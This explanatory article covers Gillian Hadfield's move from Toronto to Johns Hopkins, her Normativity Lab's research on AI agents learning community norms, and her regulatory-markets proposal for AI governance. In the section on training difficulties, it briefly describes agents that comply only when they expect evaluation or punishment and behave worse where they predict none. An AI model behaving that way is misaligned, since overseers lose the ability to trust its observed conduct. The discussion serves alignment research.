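# The founding of Gillian Hadfield's AI alignment and governance group at Johns Hopkins

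## The move from Toronto and the Johns Hopkins professorship

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, leads the Normativity Lab, a research group at Johns Hopkins University that studies how human societies make and enforce rules and uses the findings to design AI systems that can follow them. The lab works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend and in line with their values and norms. Hadfield also works on AI governance, the laws, regulators and other institutions that control how companies build and use these systems. The title of her chair at Johns Hopkins includes both terms. She joined the university on July 1, 2024, after six years at the University of Toronto. Nearly all of the public record of the move comes from Hadfield or the two universities, so it includes clear dates and titles but little about motives.

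### Hadfield's career before the move

Hadfield trained in both law and economics at Stanford, taking a law degree in 1988 and a doctorate in economics in 1990. Her thesis was on long-term contracts, and according to her curriculum vitae the economic theorists Paul Milgrom and Kenneth Arrow sat on the committee. She told Patel (2025), in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*, that she combined the two fields because she had read John Rawls's theory of justice as an undergraduate and wanted to study his questions about just institutions with formal methods. Her first post was at Berkeley, where she chose the law school over an economics department because she expected more flexibility there. She then taught law at Toronto until 2001 and spent the next seventeen years at the University of Southern California, first in law and later also in economics. In 2018 she returned to Toronto as a professor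 of law and of strategic management. She told Patel that she moved because she was starting to work on AI, and Toronto offered computer scientists to collaborate with and an affiliation with the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in the city. She also advised OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on policy until 2023. Hadfield's *Bio* and curriculum vitae date the start of that role to 2018, while Johns Hopkins University's faculty profile, *Gillian K. Hadfield*, gives 2019.

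In 2019 Hadfield became the first director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which the University of Toronto set up after a large gift that year from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. The institute studies the ethical and social consequences of AI and other new technologies. According to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, it aims to push AI development toward safety and human welfare, with researchers from many disciplines on the university's three campuses. Hadfield also held the institute's research chair, the Schwartz Reisman Chair in Technology and Society, for a five-year term. Her directorship ended six months before her term in the chair.

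### December 2023 to July 2024

Hadfield stepped down as director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute in December 2023. Kelly Lyons, a professor in the Faculty of Information and one of the institute's three associate directors, became interim director on January 1, 2024. In its announcement, the institute presented this as an internal handover. Hadfield would keep the research chair, and had recently become a senior fellow of AI2050, a research fellowship program now run by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. She promised to support Lyons and to keep contributing to the institute through research on the development and regulation of AI. Nobody quoted in the announcement hinted at a move to another university.

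That January Hadfield gave a talk at Johns Hopkins titled "Normativity and the AI Alignment Problem". The talk is only weak evidence that her recruitment had begun. Her curriculum vitae lists it without giving the occasion, and between February and April she also spoke at Arizona State University, at Stanford, in Switzerland and in Barbados.

Hadfield (2024) announced on social media on June 3, 2024, that she would join two Johns Hopkins faculties on July 1, the new School of Government and Policy in Washington and the computer science department in the School of Engineering. The only reason she gave publicly for the move, in the same post, was that it was an "amazing opportunity to amplify my work on AI policy and alignment".

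She discussed the move again in August 2024, a few weeks into the job, when Patel interviewed her at an AI conference in Jeju, South Korea. The interview was not published until May 2025. She called the move exciting and said the new school was for working out how to think about governance and policy in a technological world. She also said that her computer science appointment was part-time and her first in that discipline. This fits the reason in the June post and adds detail. Neither the post nor the interview includes a reason for leaving Toronto, as distinct from a reason for joining Johns Hopkins.

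At Toronto, Hadfield's term in the research chair ended that same June. The successors took office on July 1, the day she started at Johns Hopkins. David Lie, a computer security researcher, became director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for four years. The university split Hadfield's chair into two and appointed Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, both associate professors of computer science, as Schwartz Reisman Chairs for five years each. According to the institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024), both were also working with the AI company Anthropic at the time, Grosse on its alignment team and Duvenaud on ways to test for and limit catastrophic misalignment in future models.

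Three technical researchers succeeded Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, though Lie also holds an appointment in the Faculty of Law and does some of his research on the gap between technology and policy. Toronto continued to pursue AI safety after Hadfield left. Lie told the University of Toronto that one of his top priorities was to make the institute and the university the primary places in Canada, and perhaps in the world, for discussion and research on AI safety. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist who works on alignment, stayed on as associate director. The institute and the university both announced the succession as the end of a term, without mentioning Johns Hopkins.

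### The Bloomberg Distinguished Professorship

Hadfield is now Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance. The chair belongs to a program that began in January 2013 with a $350 million gift from Michael Bloomberg, a 1964 Johns Hopkins graduate who was then mayor of New York. Research Professional News (2013) reported that $250 million of the gift would fund interdisciplinary work, as part of a drive to raise $1 billion for that purpose. The gift was to create fifty professorships and, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, 2,600 scholarships for students in need. The plan was to fill ten of the chairs from within the university and forty from outside.

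The program requires each holder to have appointments in at least two divisions or disciplines (a division, at Johns Hopkins, is a school such as engineering or medicine). The aim is to recruit people whose work no single department covers and have them teach and supervise in more than one. Holders have included a malaria researcher, a scholar of medieval literature and a specialist in computer vision and machine learning. Hadfield has one post in a policy school and another in an engineering school, so her appointments span two divisions as well as two disciplines.

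In December 2021 the university announced that it would double the program to one hundred chairs, again with Bloomberg's money. Bloomberg Philanthropies gives the same total. The expansion also changed recruitment. Most of the new professors were to join "clusters", groups that existing faculty propose around a shared problem and that hire junior faculty along with the senior chairs. Neither the Johns Hopkins University profile nor Hadfield's own biography puts her in the cluster on artificial intelligence and society, though it seems the natural place for a chair in AI alignment and governance.

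Earlier sources suggest that Hadfield became a Bloomberg professor about a year after she joined Johns Hopkins in July 2024, though many accounts treat the two as simultaneous. The June 2024 post names the two schools but doesn't mention a Bloomberg chair. The biography in Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield* calls her "Professor of Government and Policy and Research Professor in Computer Science". *Gillian K. Hadfield*, a contributor's page at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, uses similar wording and also omits the Bloomberg chair. Schmidt Sciences now lists the Bloomberg title on its page above the older biography.

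Johns Hopkins University's *AI Policy Researcher* (2025), a June 17 advertisement for a post working with Hadfield, already used her new title. The university announced the chair on its news site on June 26. She was installed in the program that same year.

According to the sources, Hadfield's job at Johns Hopkins began on July 1, 2024, and she was using the Bloomberg title by mid-June 2025. Her Johns Hopkins faculty profile gives 2024 as the year she joined and lists only her current title. Her curriculum vitae lists the chair without a start date and includes no earlier Johns Hopkins post. Anyone relying on those two documents alone would date the chair to July 2024. The university may have agreed to the chair then and waited a year to announce it; nothing published rules that out.

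### A policy school in Washington and a computer science department in Baltimore

When Hadfield arrived, computer science at Johns Hopkins was an established department with a doctoral program, part of the Whiting School of Engineering in Baltimore, but the School of Government and Policy was mostly a plan. The university had announced the school on October 6, 2023, and BestColleges (2023) reported that it would launch by fall 2026 in downtown Washington, in the former building of the Newseum, a museum of journalism. The search for a dean had not yet begun then. The university later advertised the job in Johns Hopkins University's *Founding Dean of the School of Government and Policy*. Johns Hopkins University's *William G. Howell* lists the inaugural dean as William Howell, a political scientist who studies the American presidency and the separation of powers.

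The school's opening may have been delayed. *Associate Dean of Strategic Communications & Marketing*, another Johns Hopkins University job advertisement, lists the opening as 2027. The university may instead have been counting from a different event, such as the arrival of the first full class. Either way, Hadfield joined at least two years before the school was due to open, so she had a chance to help shape it but few if any policy students to teach at first.

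The policy school is the university's first new academic division since 2007. From the beginning, it has had a focus on AI and a building on Pennsylvania Avenue, close to Congress and the federal agencies. Johns Hopkins University's *About Us* lists AI, science and innovation as one of the school's three main areas of work, alongside cities and communities, and governance and democracy. The university promotes it as the first school of government to treat AI as part of the foundation. Other policy schools would dispute that claim, but hiring a specialist in AI governance so early is consistent with it. Hadfield's office is in the Pennsylvania Avenue building, where she also co-directed a three-week governance fellowship in 2026.

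By late 2024 Hadfield was recruiting a postdoctoral fellow and PhD students in the engineering school's computer science department. PhD applicants had to apply to the department's own program by December 15, 2024, less than six months after she arrived, and name her as their preferred supervisor. The policy school was still being planned, so the department was the practical route for research students.

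Another reason is that Hadfield's group needs computer science students for its research, and a policy school does not usually admit them. Hadfield told Patel in the Jeju interview that she cannot program, though she thought she would need to learn at some point. Her training in game theory gives her much of the mathematics, since economists and AI researchers both model agents that pursue goals. But her work also uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, which means training several AI agents by reward while they act in a shared environment. She said her students and postdocs can build these systems, and she can discuss the design with them and judge the result. When she started in the field, she could put what she called every stupid question to her sons, who were both in computer science. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, has been her co-author on AI alignment since at least 2019.

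Hadfield's main base is the policy school, and in August 2024 she described her computer science appointment as part-time. According to the Johns Hopkins University profile, however, she leads the Normativity Lab in the Department of Computer Science. The lab therefore belongs to her part-time appointment and is about forty miles from her office. Technical work is generally based in Baltimore and policy work in Washington, but the university advertised the policy researcher's post in Baltimore.

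The title of Hadfield's course, "AI Safety, Alignment, and Governance", covers both the technical problem and the institutional one, much as her chair does. AI safety, the broadest of the three terms, covers research meant to keep AI systems reliable and prevent them from doing serious harm. Hadfield's curriculum vitae lists the class as a computer science course, dated August 2025, a little over a year after the move, and her faculty page at the policy school lists it too. Neither entry includes a syllabus or shows how she divides the term between the two problems or how much programming she expects of students.

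### What remained in Toronto

Hadfield kept her ties to Toronto in July 2024 and was at first on leave. The older biography at Schmidt Sciences describes her as a Johns Hopkins professor on leave from both her Toronto posts, in law and in strategic management. A professor on leave can normally return to the job, so the move was reversible for a time, at least formally.

Hadfield's leave from Toronto later ended, and she now describes herself as professor of law there on a "status-only" basis, a category the university uses for academics whose main employment is elsewhere. Her curriculum vitae lists the professorship of strategic management as a past position. She gives no date for either change. The older biography describes her as on leave and doesn't mention the Bloomberg chair, so the leave probably covered much of her first year at Johns Hopkins.

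She is also still a faculty affiliate of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. In June 2025, a year after her chair there ended, she took part in a session at the institute on communications strategy for regulatory markets, her proposal for licensed private firms to oversee AI companies on the government's behalf.

In October 2022 the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2022) announced that Hadfield had become a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a position with dedicated research money under Canada's national AI strategy. She was the first social scientist affiliated with the Vector Institute to get one. The chair ran until 2025, though several profiles written before then, including the Knight First Amendment Institute's, still give it as current. The Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield* still lists her as a faculty member, with her Johns Hopkins title.

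## The alignment mission: AI that can learn and follow human norms

The Normativity Lab's website opens with two questions: how to ensure that AI systems align with human values and norms, and how to guarantee that AI will maintain and improve the cooperative economic, political and social systems that people have built. Most alignment researchers ask the first question in some form. The second sets a harder standard, because an AI agent could carry out its owner's every instruction and still damage the trust that lets strangers trade with each other.

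Hadfield's answer to both questions is to build AI that can enter an unfamiliar community, work out from people's behavior what is acceptable there, and act accordingly, as a person does.

### Definitions

In her Toronto-era project statement for Schmidt Sciences, Hadfield defines normativity as the practice of classing behavior as "ok" or "not ok" and then getting people to choose what is "ok". An earlier paper, *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018), puts more weight on punishment, defining normativity as classing some actions as sanctionable and punishing the people who do them. The difference is small, because punishment in this work includes mockery, criticism and refusing to do business with someone. Both definitions describe what a group treats as wrong, whether or not it is wrong.

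Normative competence is an agent's ability to recognize, follow and take part in a community's rules, including rules that differ between communities or change. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* defines it most narrowly, as the computational ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behavior and adjust. The Knight First Amendment Institute published this research agenda, by Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in March 2026. The agenda distinguishes competence from normative compliance, which means following the community's rules even when nobody is likely to punish a violation, so an agent can be competent without being compliant.

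A normative institution is a shared source, such as a court or council, that tells a community which behavior is acceptable. The papers usually call it a classification institution. It doesn't need its own police, and it can be entirely implicit, so that people learn the rules only by watching what others do and punish. In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield even counted coworkers' arguments about who left the milk out as a normative institution, since such arguments have rules too. On this account, a source is authoritative because it is common knowledge that everyone else will look to it when deciding what to punish.

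### Rule lists, preferences and the MINT lab

In the talk, Hadfield mainly criticized the idea that developers can extract values from people or documents and put them into a model. One method she criticized is constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles. She argued that a constitution makes little sense without institutions to settle what open-ended phrases such as "due process" require. Developers have since moved somewhat toward her position. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how Anthropic, in a newer constitution for its models, weighs clear rules against judgment, which can adapt to situations the rules did not anticipate. But a model with good judgment may still not know what a particular community currently accepts.

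Hadfield made a similar argument against reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it toward the ones they choose. In her view, RLHF treats values as facts found in individual minds. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," she told Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. An equilibrium here is a pattern of behavior that lasts because each person is responding to what everyone else does.

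That description is a little unfair to RLHF. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the people who compare answers are typically applying standards such as harmlessness rather than reporting what they would like as users, so the method already transmits some norms. Hadfield made a stronger objection when someone at the talk asked whether RLHF could extract a person's internal model of the shared norms. She agreed that people have such a model but said that the norms keep changing, and gave mask-wearing during COVID as an example.

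"Normative competence" has a second meaning at Johns Hopkins. The MINT Research Lab (Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory), led by the philosopher Seth Lazar, uses the term to mean the quality of a model's reasoning, in practice mostly moral reasoning. The lab tests whether a model notices what matters in a case, bases its reasons on those features, reasons from them to a verdict, and judges consistently across cases. It mostly ignores whether the verdict is right, because reasonable people disagree about that. Its test areas include insurance claims and military targeting.

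A model could do well by one lab's standard and badly by the other's. It might reason carefully about an insurance claim but miss an unwritten office rule, or predict exactly what the neighbors will punish but be unable to explain why. The labs are not rivals, though. Lazar and Hadfield coauthored a 2025 paper with others on infrastructure for AI agents, and Lazar commented on the 2026 agenda.

### From incomplete instructions to shared enforcement

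Hadfield borrows an example from the AI safety literature in which a developer rewards a robot for each box it carries across a room. After training, someone puts a vase in the robot's path, and the robot knocks it over because nothing in its training concerned vases. Hadfield adds a human worker who is paid a dollar a box. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the worker walks around the vase. The worker can imagine the employer withholding pay or the neighbors hearing about a broken vase, and so fills in the missing term from the surrounding law and custom.

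Economists have long held that contracts are incomplete because no principal can list every situation an agent will meet, let alone the best response to each. Laws and norms fill some of the gaps, but they are also incomplete. Legislators write laws in general terms, and somebody has to decide how they apply to a new case. So a designer who gave an AI agent every existing law would still not have told it what to do in every situation.

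In 2012, Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a theory that human groups maintain norms by sharing both the classification of what is punishable and the work of enforcing it. An institution supplies the common classification. Ordinary members then do much of the punishing, including third-party punishment, in which people punish violations that did not hurt them. If the group punishes reliably, and its members punish the same things, selfish members will comply because violations would leave them worse off. Hadfield and her coauthors apply the model to AI because it does not assume that its agents are kind, or even human.

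The 2026 agenda considers what happens when AI agents join such a group. It uses a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The agent would choose suppliers, advertise and perhaps hire people, and each choice could break a rule that nobody had listed for it. If human buyers shun a supplier that ignores court orders but AI buyers don't, the supplier has less reason to comply. The agenda therefore calls for AI agents to help enforce rules as well as read them, for instance by refusing to deal with violators.

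The claim about incompleteness is the strongest part of this argument. The claim about enforcement is easier to dispute, since one could want AI agents to follow the rules, ask a person when in doubt, and leave all punishment to humans. The agenda contains two replies. One is that constant human supervision would cost too much when, for example, a large retailer may choose among thousands of suppliers. The other is that people would have less reason to obey the law if AI partners that never punish replaced human partners who do.

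Training raises a further difficulty. *Norms at a Price* (2026), whose authors include Kevin Baum and Felix Jahn, argues that scoring an agent's behavior selects for agents that comply when they expect evaluation. It proposes designing systems that cannot take clearly forbidden actions, and reserving learned dispositions and oversight for unclear cases. The objection is especially serious for normative competence, because an agent that adjusts to predicted punishment has a reason to behave worse where it predicts none. The agenda addresses this by making compliance a separate goal, but it offers no tested way to produce compliance, only a way to measure it.

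### Local rules and harmful rules

The agenda gives the example of a retailer's AI agent deciding whether to drop a supplier whose salesperson sends emails insulting a racial group or a political party. It describes three democratic communities that might want different decisions. One might want the agent to treat racial insults as contempt for anti-discrimination law and act on them, but ignore party politics. Another, committed to free speech, might consider both kinds of email irrelevant to business. A third might put civility first and want the agent to drop the supplier in either case.

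The group says the agent should consult the relevant community through new institutions that the agenda proposes. This works when a higher authority settles who decides. Under the US Constitution, for example, a religious group may shun members for immodest dress but may not abuse children. The agenda has no procedure for a sale between two countries with opposite rules and no common authority.

Harmful rules are a bigger problem, because the theory is neutral about what the rules require, and group punishment can sustain almost any rule. One of the agenda's examples of legal change is that businesses once had no duty to serve customers of all races and now do. Before that change, a competent AI agent running a lunch counter would have turned Black customers away wherever the community expected it.

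The group has a partial answer to what an AI agent should do about harmful rules. Its agenda is about democracies and counts private resistance to unlawful government decrees as a protection for them, so an agent need not obey every official. The group also wants developers to be able to tell an agent's deliberate challenge to a norm from ordinary misalignment. For a harmful rule that is both lawful and popular, though, its only answer is that people should change the rule. Hadfield and her coauthors decline in a footnote to pursue the idea of AI agents with better values than humans. They conjecture that it is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because displacing human ways of choosing norms would be undemocratic. Asked at the 2025 talk whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms, Hadfield called it a question for people to address through their institutions. This position is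 coherent, but it gives up the chance that an AI agent might refuse to go along with a popular injustice.

### Silly rules

Nearly all of this work predates Hadfield's time at Johns Hopkins. She was at the University of Southern California when she and Weingast published the theory, and she developed it into AI research at Toronto. The first main result was the "silly rules" model, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted in November 2018 and published in 2019.

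A rule is silly if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. Dress codes are an example, while speed limits are "important" rules because they prevent accidents. The paper's main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men smoke the feathers of their arrows, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. Ethnographers doubted that much of this helps the arrows fly, but the one man who made overlong arrows with bright feathers was mocked and did not socialize with the village. An AI system that learned arrow-making purely by function would also break the group's norms.

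The model is meant to explain why a group would bother with such rules. In it, 100 agents meet in random pairs, and each meeting involves a randomly selected rule. One agent is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. Every agent is permanently either a punisher or a non-punisher, and an outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses but still learns the bystander's type. Signaling their type slightly reduces punishers' payoff at every meeting. Any agent can leave permanently and receive zero.

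Silly rules add meetings without crowding out the important ones. To arrange this, the paper adjusts the discount factor γ, the weight that agents put on the next meeting relative to the present one:

γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

Here d is the share of meetings under silly rules. At d = 0.9, ten meetings take as much time as one meeting in a group with no silly rules, so agents get ten times as many observations. They estimate the share of punishers as α/(α + β), where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers seen so far, plus starting values that represent earlier experience.

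Silly rules were a burden in settled groups. With 60% punishers and starting values of 30 and 20, agents began with a firm, accurate estimate of the share of punishers, and as signaling costs rose, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often. When the starting values were cut to 1.2 and 0.8, the estimate was still 60%, but a few bad meetings could overturn it. At low signaling costs, about 75% of the groups with many silly rules (d = 0.9) then lasted 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average, while the surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, which made membership a net loss, the groups with many silly rules broke up fastest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* gives "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?" as the question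 that agents in such groups can easily answer.

The agents in this model know every rule from the start, so the model doesn't explain how an agent could learn one. It shows how silly rules, which are easy to follow and come up often, can reveal whether a group still enforces its important ones. The paper's lesson for AI is that a system should recognize both kinds of rule and, when it lacks the resources to follow them all, give up the silly ones first.

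### The 2022 berry experiment

The next step was to have agents learn to punish and comply from scratch. Raphael Köster of DeepMind led the work, with Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell among the coauthors. A preliminary version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), explained that the environment would supply the classification of right and wrong, so the agents would need no concept of a rule and no built-in wish to obey. The full study appeared in *PNAS* in January 2022.

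*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, used multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played in each episode of 1,000 time steps. They moved around a two-dimensional world eating berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, its later berries were worth only 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had poisoned it.

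Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. An agent that ate a taboo berry changed color in the eyes of the others, though not in its own, and anyone who hit it with the beam then made a net gain of 15. The researchers compared three conditions:

| Condition | Taboo berries | Is punishing ever profitable? |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | No |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry | Yes, against violators |
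| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and one harmless berry | Yes, against violators |

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They did learn with either set of taboos, and after the initial learning the group's total reward was higher than without rules, even including losses from punishment. Surprisingly, the groups with the pointless extra taboo did best for a while. They earned significantly more than the groups with only the important taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods, though the sixth-period difference is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

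Köster and colleagues attribute the advantage to practice. Agents learned to punish before they learned to comply. Chasing and hitting a violator is the same skill whatever the rule, so a second taboo gave them more chances to learn it, and faster punishment then taught everyone to avoid the poison. Tests on single agents in an empty room fit this explanation, since those from the silly-rule condition were quicker to punish a violator and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. More punishment early in training was correlated with less poisoning later in the important-rule populations (r = −0.79), but the correlation in the silly-rule populations was weaker and could be due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15, with 15 populations).

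The experiment does not explain where norms come from. The researchers set the taboos and gave agents large rewards for enforcing them. They acknowledge that they did not show that punishment would evolve on its own, or that silly rules arose in human societies for this reason.

### "Altared Environments"

In the berry experiment, agents could discover the hidden rule only through rewards and penalties. *Altared Environments*, a 2024 machine learning workshop paper by Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues, with Hadfield as last author, gave agents an institution to consult. The "altar" is a patch in the middle of the map that displays the approved berry color, and an agent that steps on it keeps what it saw in memory. The agent isn't told what the display means and has to learn that the color predicts which punishments will earn rewards.

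The game was also harder. Sixteen agents planted and ate berries of three colors, earning 2 points for their favorite color and 1 for the others. Berries ripened faster the more one color dominated, but planting earned nothing, so each agent did better if others planted. Half the agents preferred red and half green, and the approved color was red. A punished agent lost 10 points. In one condition, punishing did not change the punisher's score. In the other two, one with a hidden rule and one with the altar, the punisher gained a net 10 points for punishing an agent that was not red and lost 10 for punishing one that was.

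The altar agents collected the most reward. No color took over under free punishment, while both the altar and hidden-rule conditions reached more than 95% red berries. Correct punishments kept increasing in the altar condition, but agents under the hidden rule largely stopped punishing, and some went back to free-riding or planting other colors.

This is promising but limited evidence for institutions. The reward curves in *Altared Environments* include the penalty for being punished but leave out what punishers gained or lost, so they don't show the full burden of keeping order. The altar was also always right and had no competitors, whereas human newcomers often have to work out which of several authorities people heed.

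### What the 2026 agenda adds

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* proposes formal targets and designs for institutions, and reports no new experiment. It models a community as a combination of a classification scheme, a pattern of sanctions and a joint pattern of behavior. An agent doesn't know which combination it faces, so it begins with beliefs about this and updates them from feedback. It counts as normatively competent, within a margin ε, if across a range of communities it does nearly as well as an agent that knew the rules from the start. The margin can't always be small, because even an ideal learner will take some punishment if the only way to discover a rule is to break it. Compliance is measured separately by "sanction regret", the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond those in the community's equilibrium, including violations that nobody notices, with later actions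 counting for less.

The agenda would adapt some existing institutions, such as the certificate authorities that verify websites, and create new ones called Model Specification Institutions. In these, a citizen assembly, expert panel or digital jury would write down a community's standards, then produce example cases and reward models for training AI. An AI agent facing an unclear case could send a query while it worked and receive a human jury's ruling, or a prediction of one. Members would be chosen through democratic procedures, not by AI companies. A retailers' association could run a voluntary version, and a state could run one that answers queries about whether a court order is valid.

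This makes the altar something a government or trade group could try to build. It also brings back the problem of incompleteness, because the institution's document will have gaps too. The agenda proposes keeping people available to rule on new cases, which would be slow and expensive if millions of agents requested rulings at once. Predicting the rulings would be faster, but the agent would then rely on another model's estimate of what people think.

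### From berry worlds to language models

The simulation results transfer unevenly to agents built on language models. The 2018 argument is the most likely to transfer because it is about information. Any agent that can observe enforcement and update sensibly should learn more from a group that enforces often. The practice effect from 2022 probably transfers less well. Those agents started with random movements and trained for about a billion time steps, and much of what they practiced was catching and hitting a target. A language model can already criticize someone or refuse a request.

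Language models also arrive with many norms from their training text, which may help or mislead them in a new community, and they may have only a few conversations in which to learn the local rules. In the berry worlds, a change of color showed every onlooker who had broken a rule. Real communities seldom label violations so clearly, and current models may struggle without such labels. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents copied other agents' irrelevant habits along with the enforced rule, even when copying them was to their disadvantage.

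## The governance work: regulatory markets and policy programs

Alongside her alignment research on AI agents that can learn a community's rules, Hadfield studies who should write and enforce the rules for the companies that build those agents. Her main proposal is the regulatory market, in which firms must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and supervises. She developed most of it before she came to Johns Hopkins. Since her move, several US states have taken up a related but weaker idea.

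### How a regulatory market works

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the fullest description of the scheme. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a company that the scheme would regulate.

The government chooses the outcomes and leaves the methods open. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring. Private organizations then apply for licenses to regulate, and each must show that its methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several and requires every AI firm in the field to sign a contract with one of them. The regulator can set technical requirements for the firm, monitor it and fine it. Firms may switch regulators, so regulators compete on cost and method, but they are not supposed to compete on results because all of them must meet the same outcome. The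 government audits those results and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator that falls short.

Suppose a government decides that banking chatbots may give false information about fees in at most 1 answer in 1,000, and it licenses two regulators. Regulator A asks each new version of a chatbot 20,000 test questions before release and charges $200,000 a year. Regulator B uses software to check samples of live conversations and charges $120,000 a year. A firm that updates its chatbot every week picks B because A's tests would delay every update. At the end of the year, the government samples answers from both regulators' clients and finds 0.6 false answers per 1,000 under A and 3 per 1,000 under B. It suspends B's license, and the firm has to move to A or withdraw its chatbot. The government doesn't have to work out how to regulate chatbots, but it does have to count false answers accurately.

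Hadfield and Clark want these markets to cross borders. In their example, seven regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups fairly. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the output, and one uses jury-like human panels. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the data audits. A company that hires one of the statistical regulators can sell in all three countries, even though the three governments have not agreed on a common standard.

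### The technical and democratic deficits

The scheme is meant to fix two failures, one of which Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit: governments can't turn their goals into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) adds that private companies hold most of the knowledge of how the leading models work. AI regulators also have much less established science than drug regulators do about which risks to test for and how. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since repealed, made some developers report the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but did not specify the tests. One Chinese standard is more specific, requiring a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that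 nobody knows how this affects the quality or cost of the models.

The other failure is the democratic deficit. When governments hold back, AI companies and industry standards bodies decide how much risk the public should bear. In 2021, for example, the International Organization for Standardization published a technical report on bias in AI that offers statistical measures of unfairness. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialized regulators decide what counts as discrimination. Unlike engineers on a standards committee, they answer to the public.

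A regulatory market improves matters by returning the choice of outcome to the government, but how much of that choice it returns depends on how precisely the government specifies the outcome. If the government asks only for "reasonably low" accident rates, the private regulator still makes much of the value judgment.

### Lenient regulators

Firms might choose the most lenient regulator, causing a race to the bottom. The host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution pressed Hadfield on this risk in the episode *Private Governance*. Hadfield and Clark reply that leniency is unprofitable if a regulator loses its license for it, since its market share then falls to zero. Rival regulators would also have a reason to expose cheating.

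Comparing regulators by their results works for self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent enough to count. It works much less well for rare disasters. Hadfield and Clark's main example is the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, and no government can wait for enough attacks to compare regulators. They propose that an expert group judge whether each regulator's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model doesn't pose this risk. That may be the best available method, but it requires the government to judge the quality of the tests, which takes expertise that Hadfield and Clark assume it lacks.

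Another problem is that few companies build the most advanced models. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three AI companies could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. In the invented example, suspending Regulator B left Regulator A with a monopoly. A government facing that outcome might well overlook B's results.

### Captured regulators

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A private regulator seems especially exposed because the firms it oversees are its customers. Hadfield replies that public regulators already face lobbying, tight budgets and the prospect of jobs in industry. She argues that a private regulator with its own revenue could afford better experts and would be harder to mislead. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely than under public regulation, and may be less likely. Hadfield and Clark add that a government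 might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies.

The comparison with public regulators is fair, but the conclusion is conjecture. The closest existing body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American securities brokers and is supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. It has no competitors, and the commission approves its rules instead of licensing it based on its results, so its record is weak evidence for or against that conclusion.

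Hadfield and Clark's own cautionary cases are more worrying. Credit rating agencies failed before the 2008 financial crisis, when they had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for mistakes. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on the company to certify its own aircraft and had too little money to check its work. In both cases, the government did not closely supervise the private body doing the checking. Hadfield and Clark treat this as a reason to fund oversight properly, and they admit that their model cannot supply the political will. So the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Regulatory markets could make good oversight cheaper, but a government already captured by industry would license regulators that industry also controls.

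### From a 2017 book to state law

Hadfield introduced regulatory markets in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World* as a response to the complexity of the global economy. Clark and Hadfield applied the idea to AI in their paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* in December 2019, when both were affiliated with OpenAI. Their example was attacks on the AI models in commercial drones.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto promoted the proposal and tried to make it practical. In April 2024, two months before Hadfield announced her move, it brought together 33 experts to work out how a government might set up such a market. The institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* presents their report as groundwork for a roadmap. The law journal *Jurimetrics* published the final version of Hadfield and Clark's article in 2026, listing Johns Hopkins as her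 affiliation.

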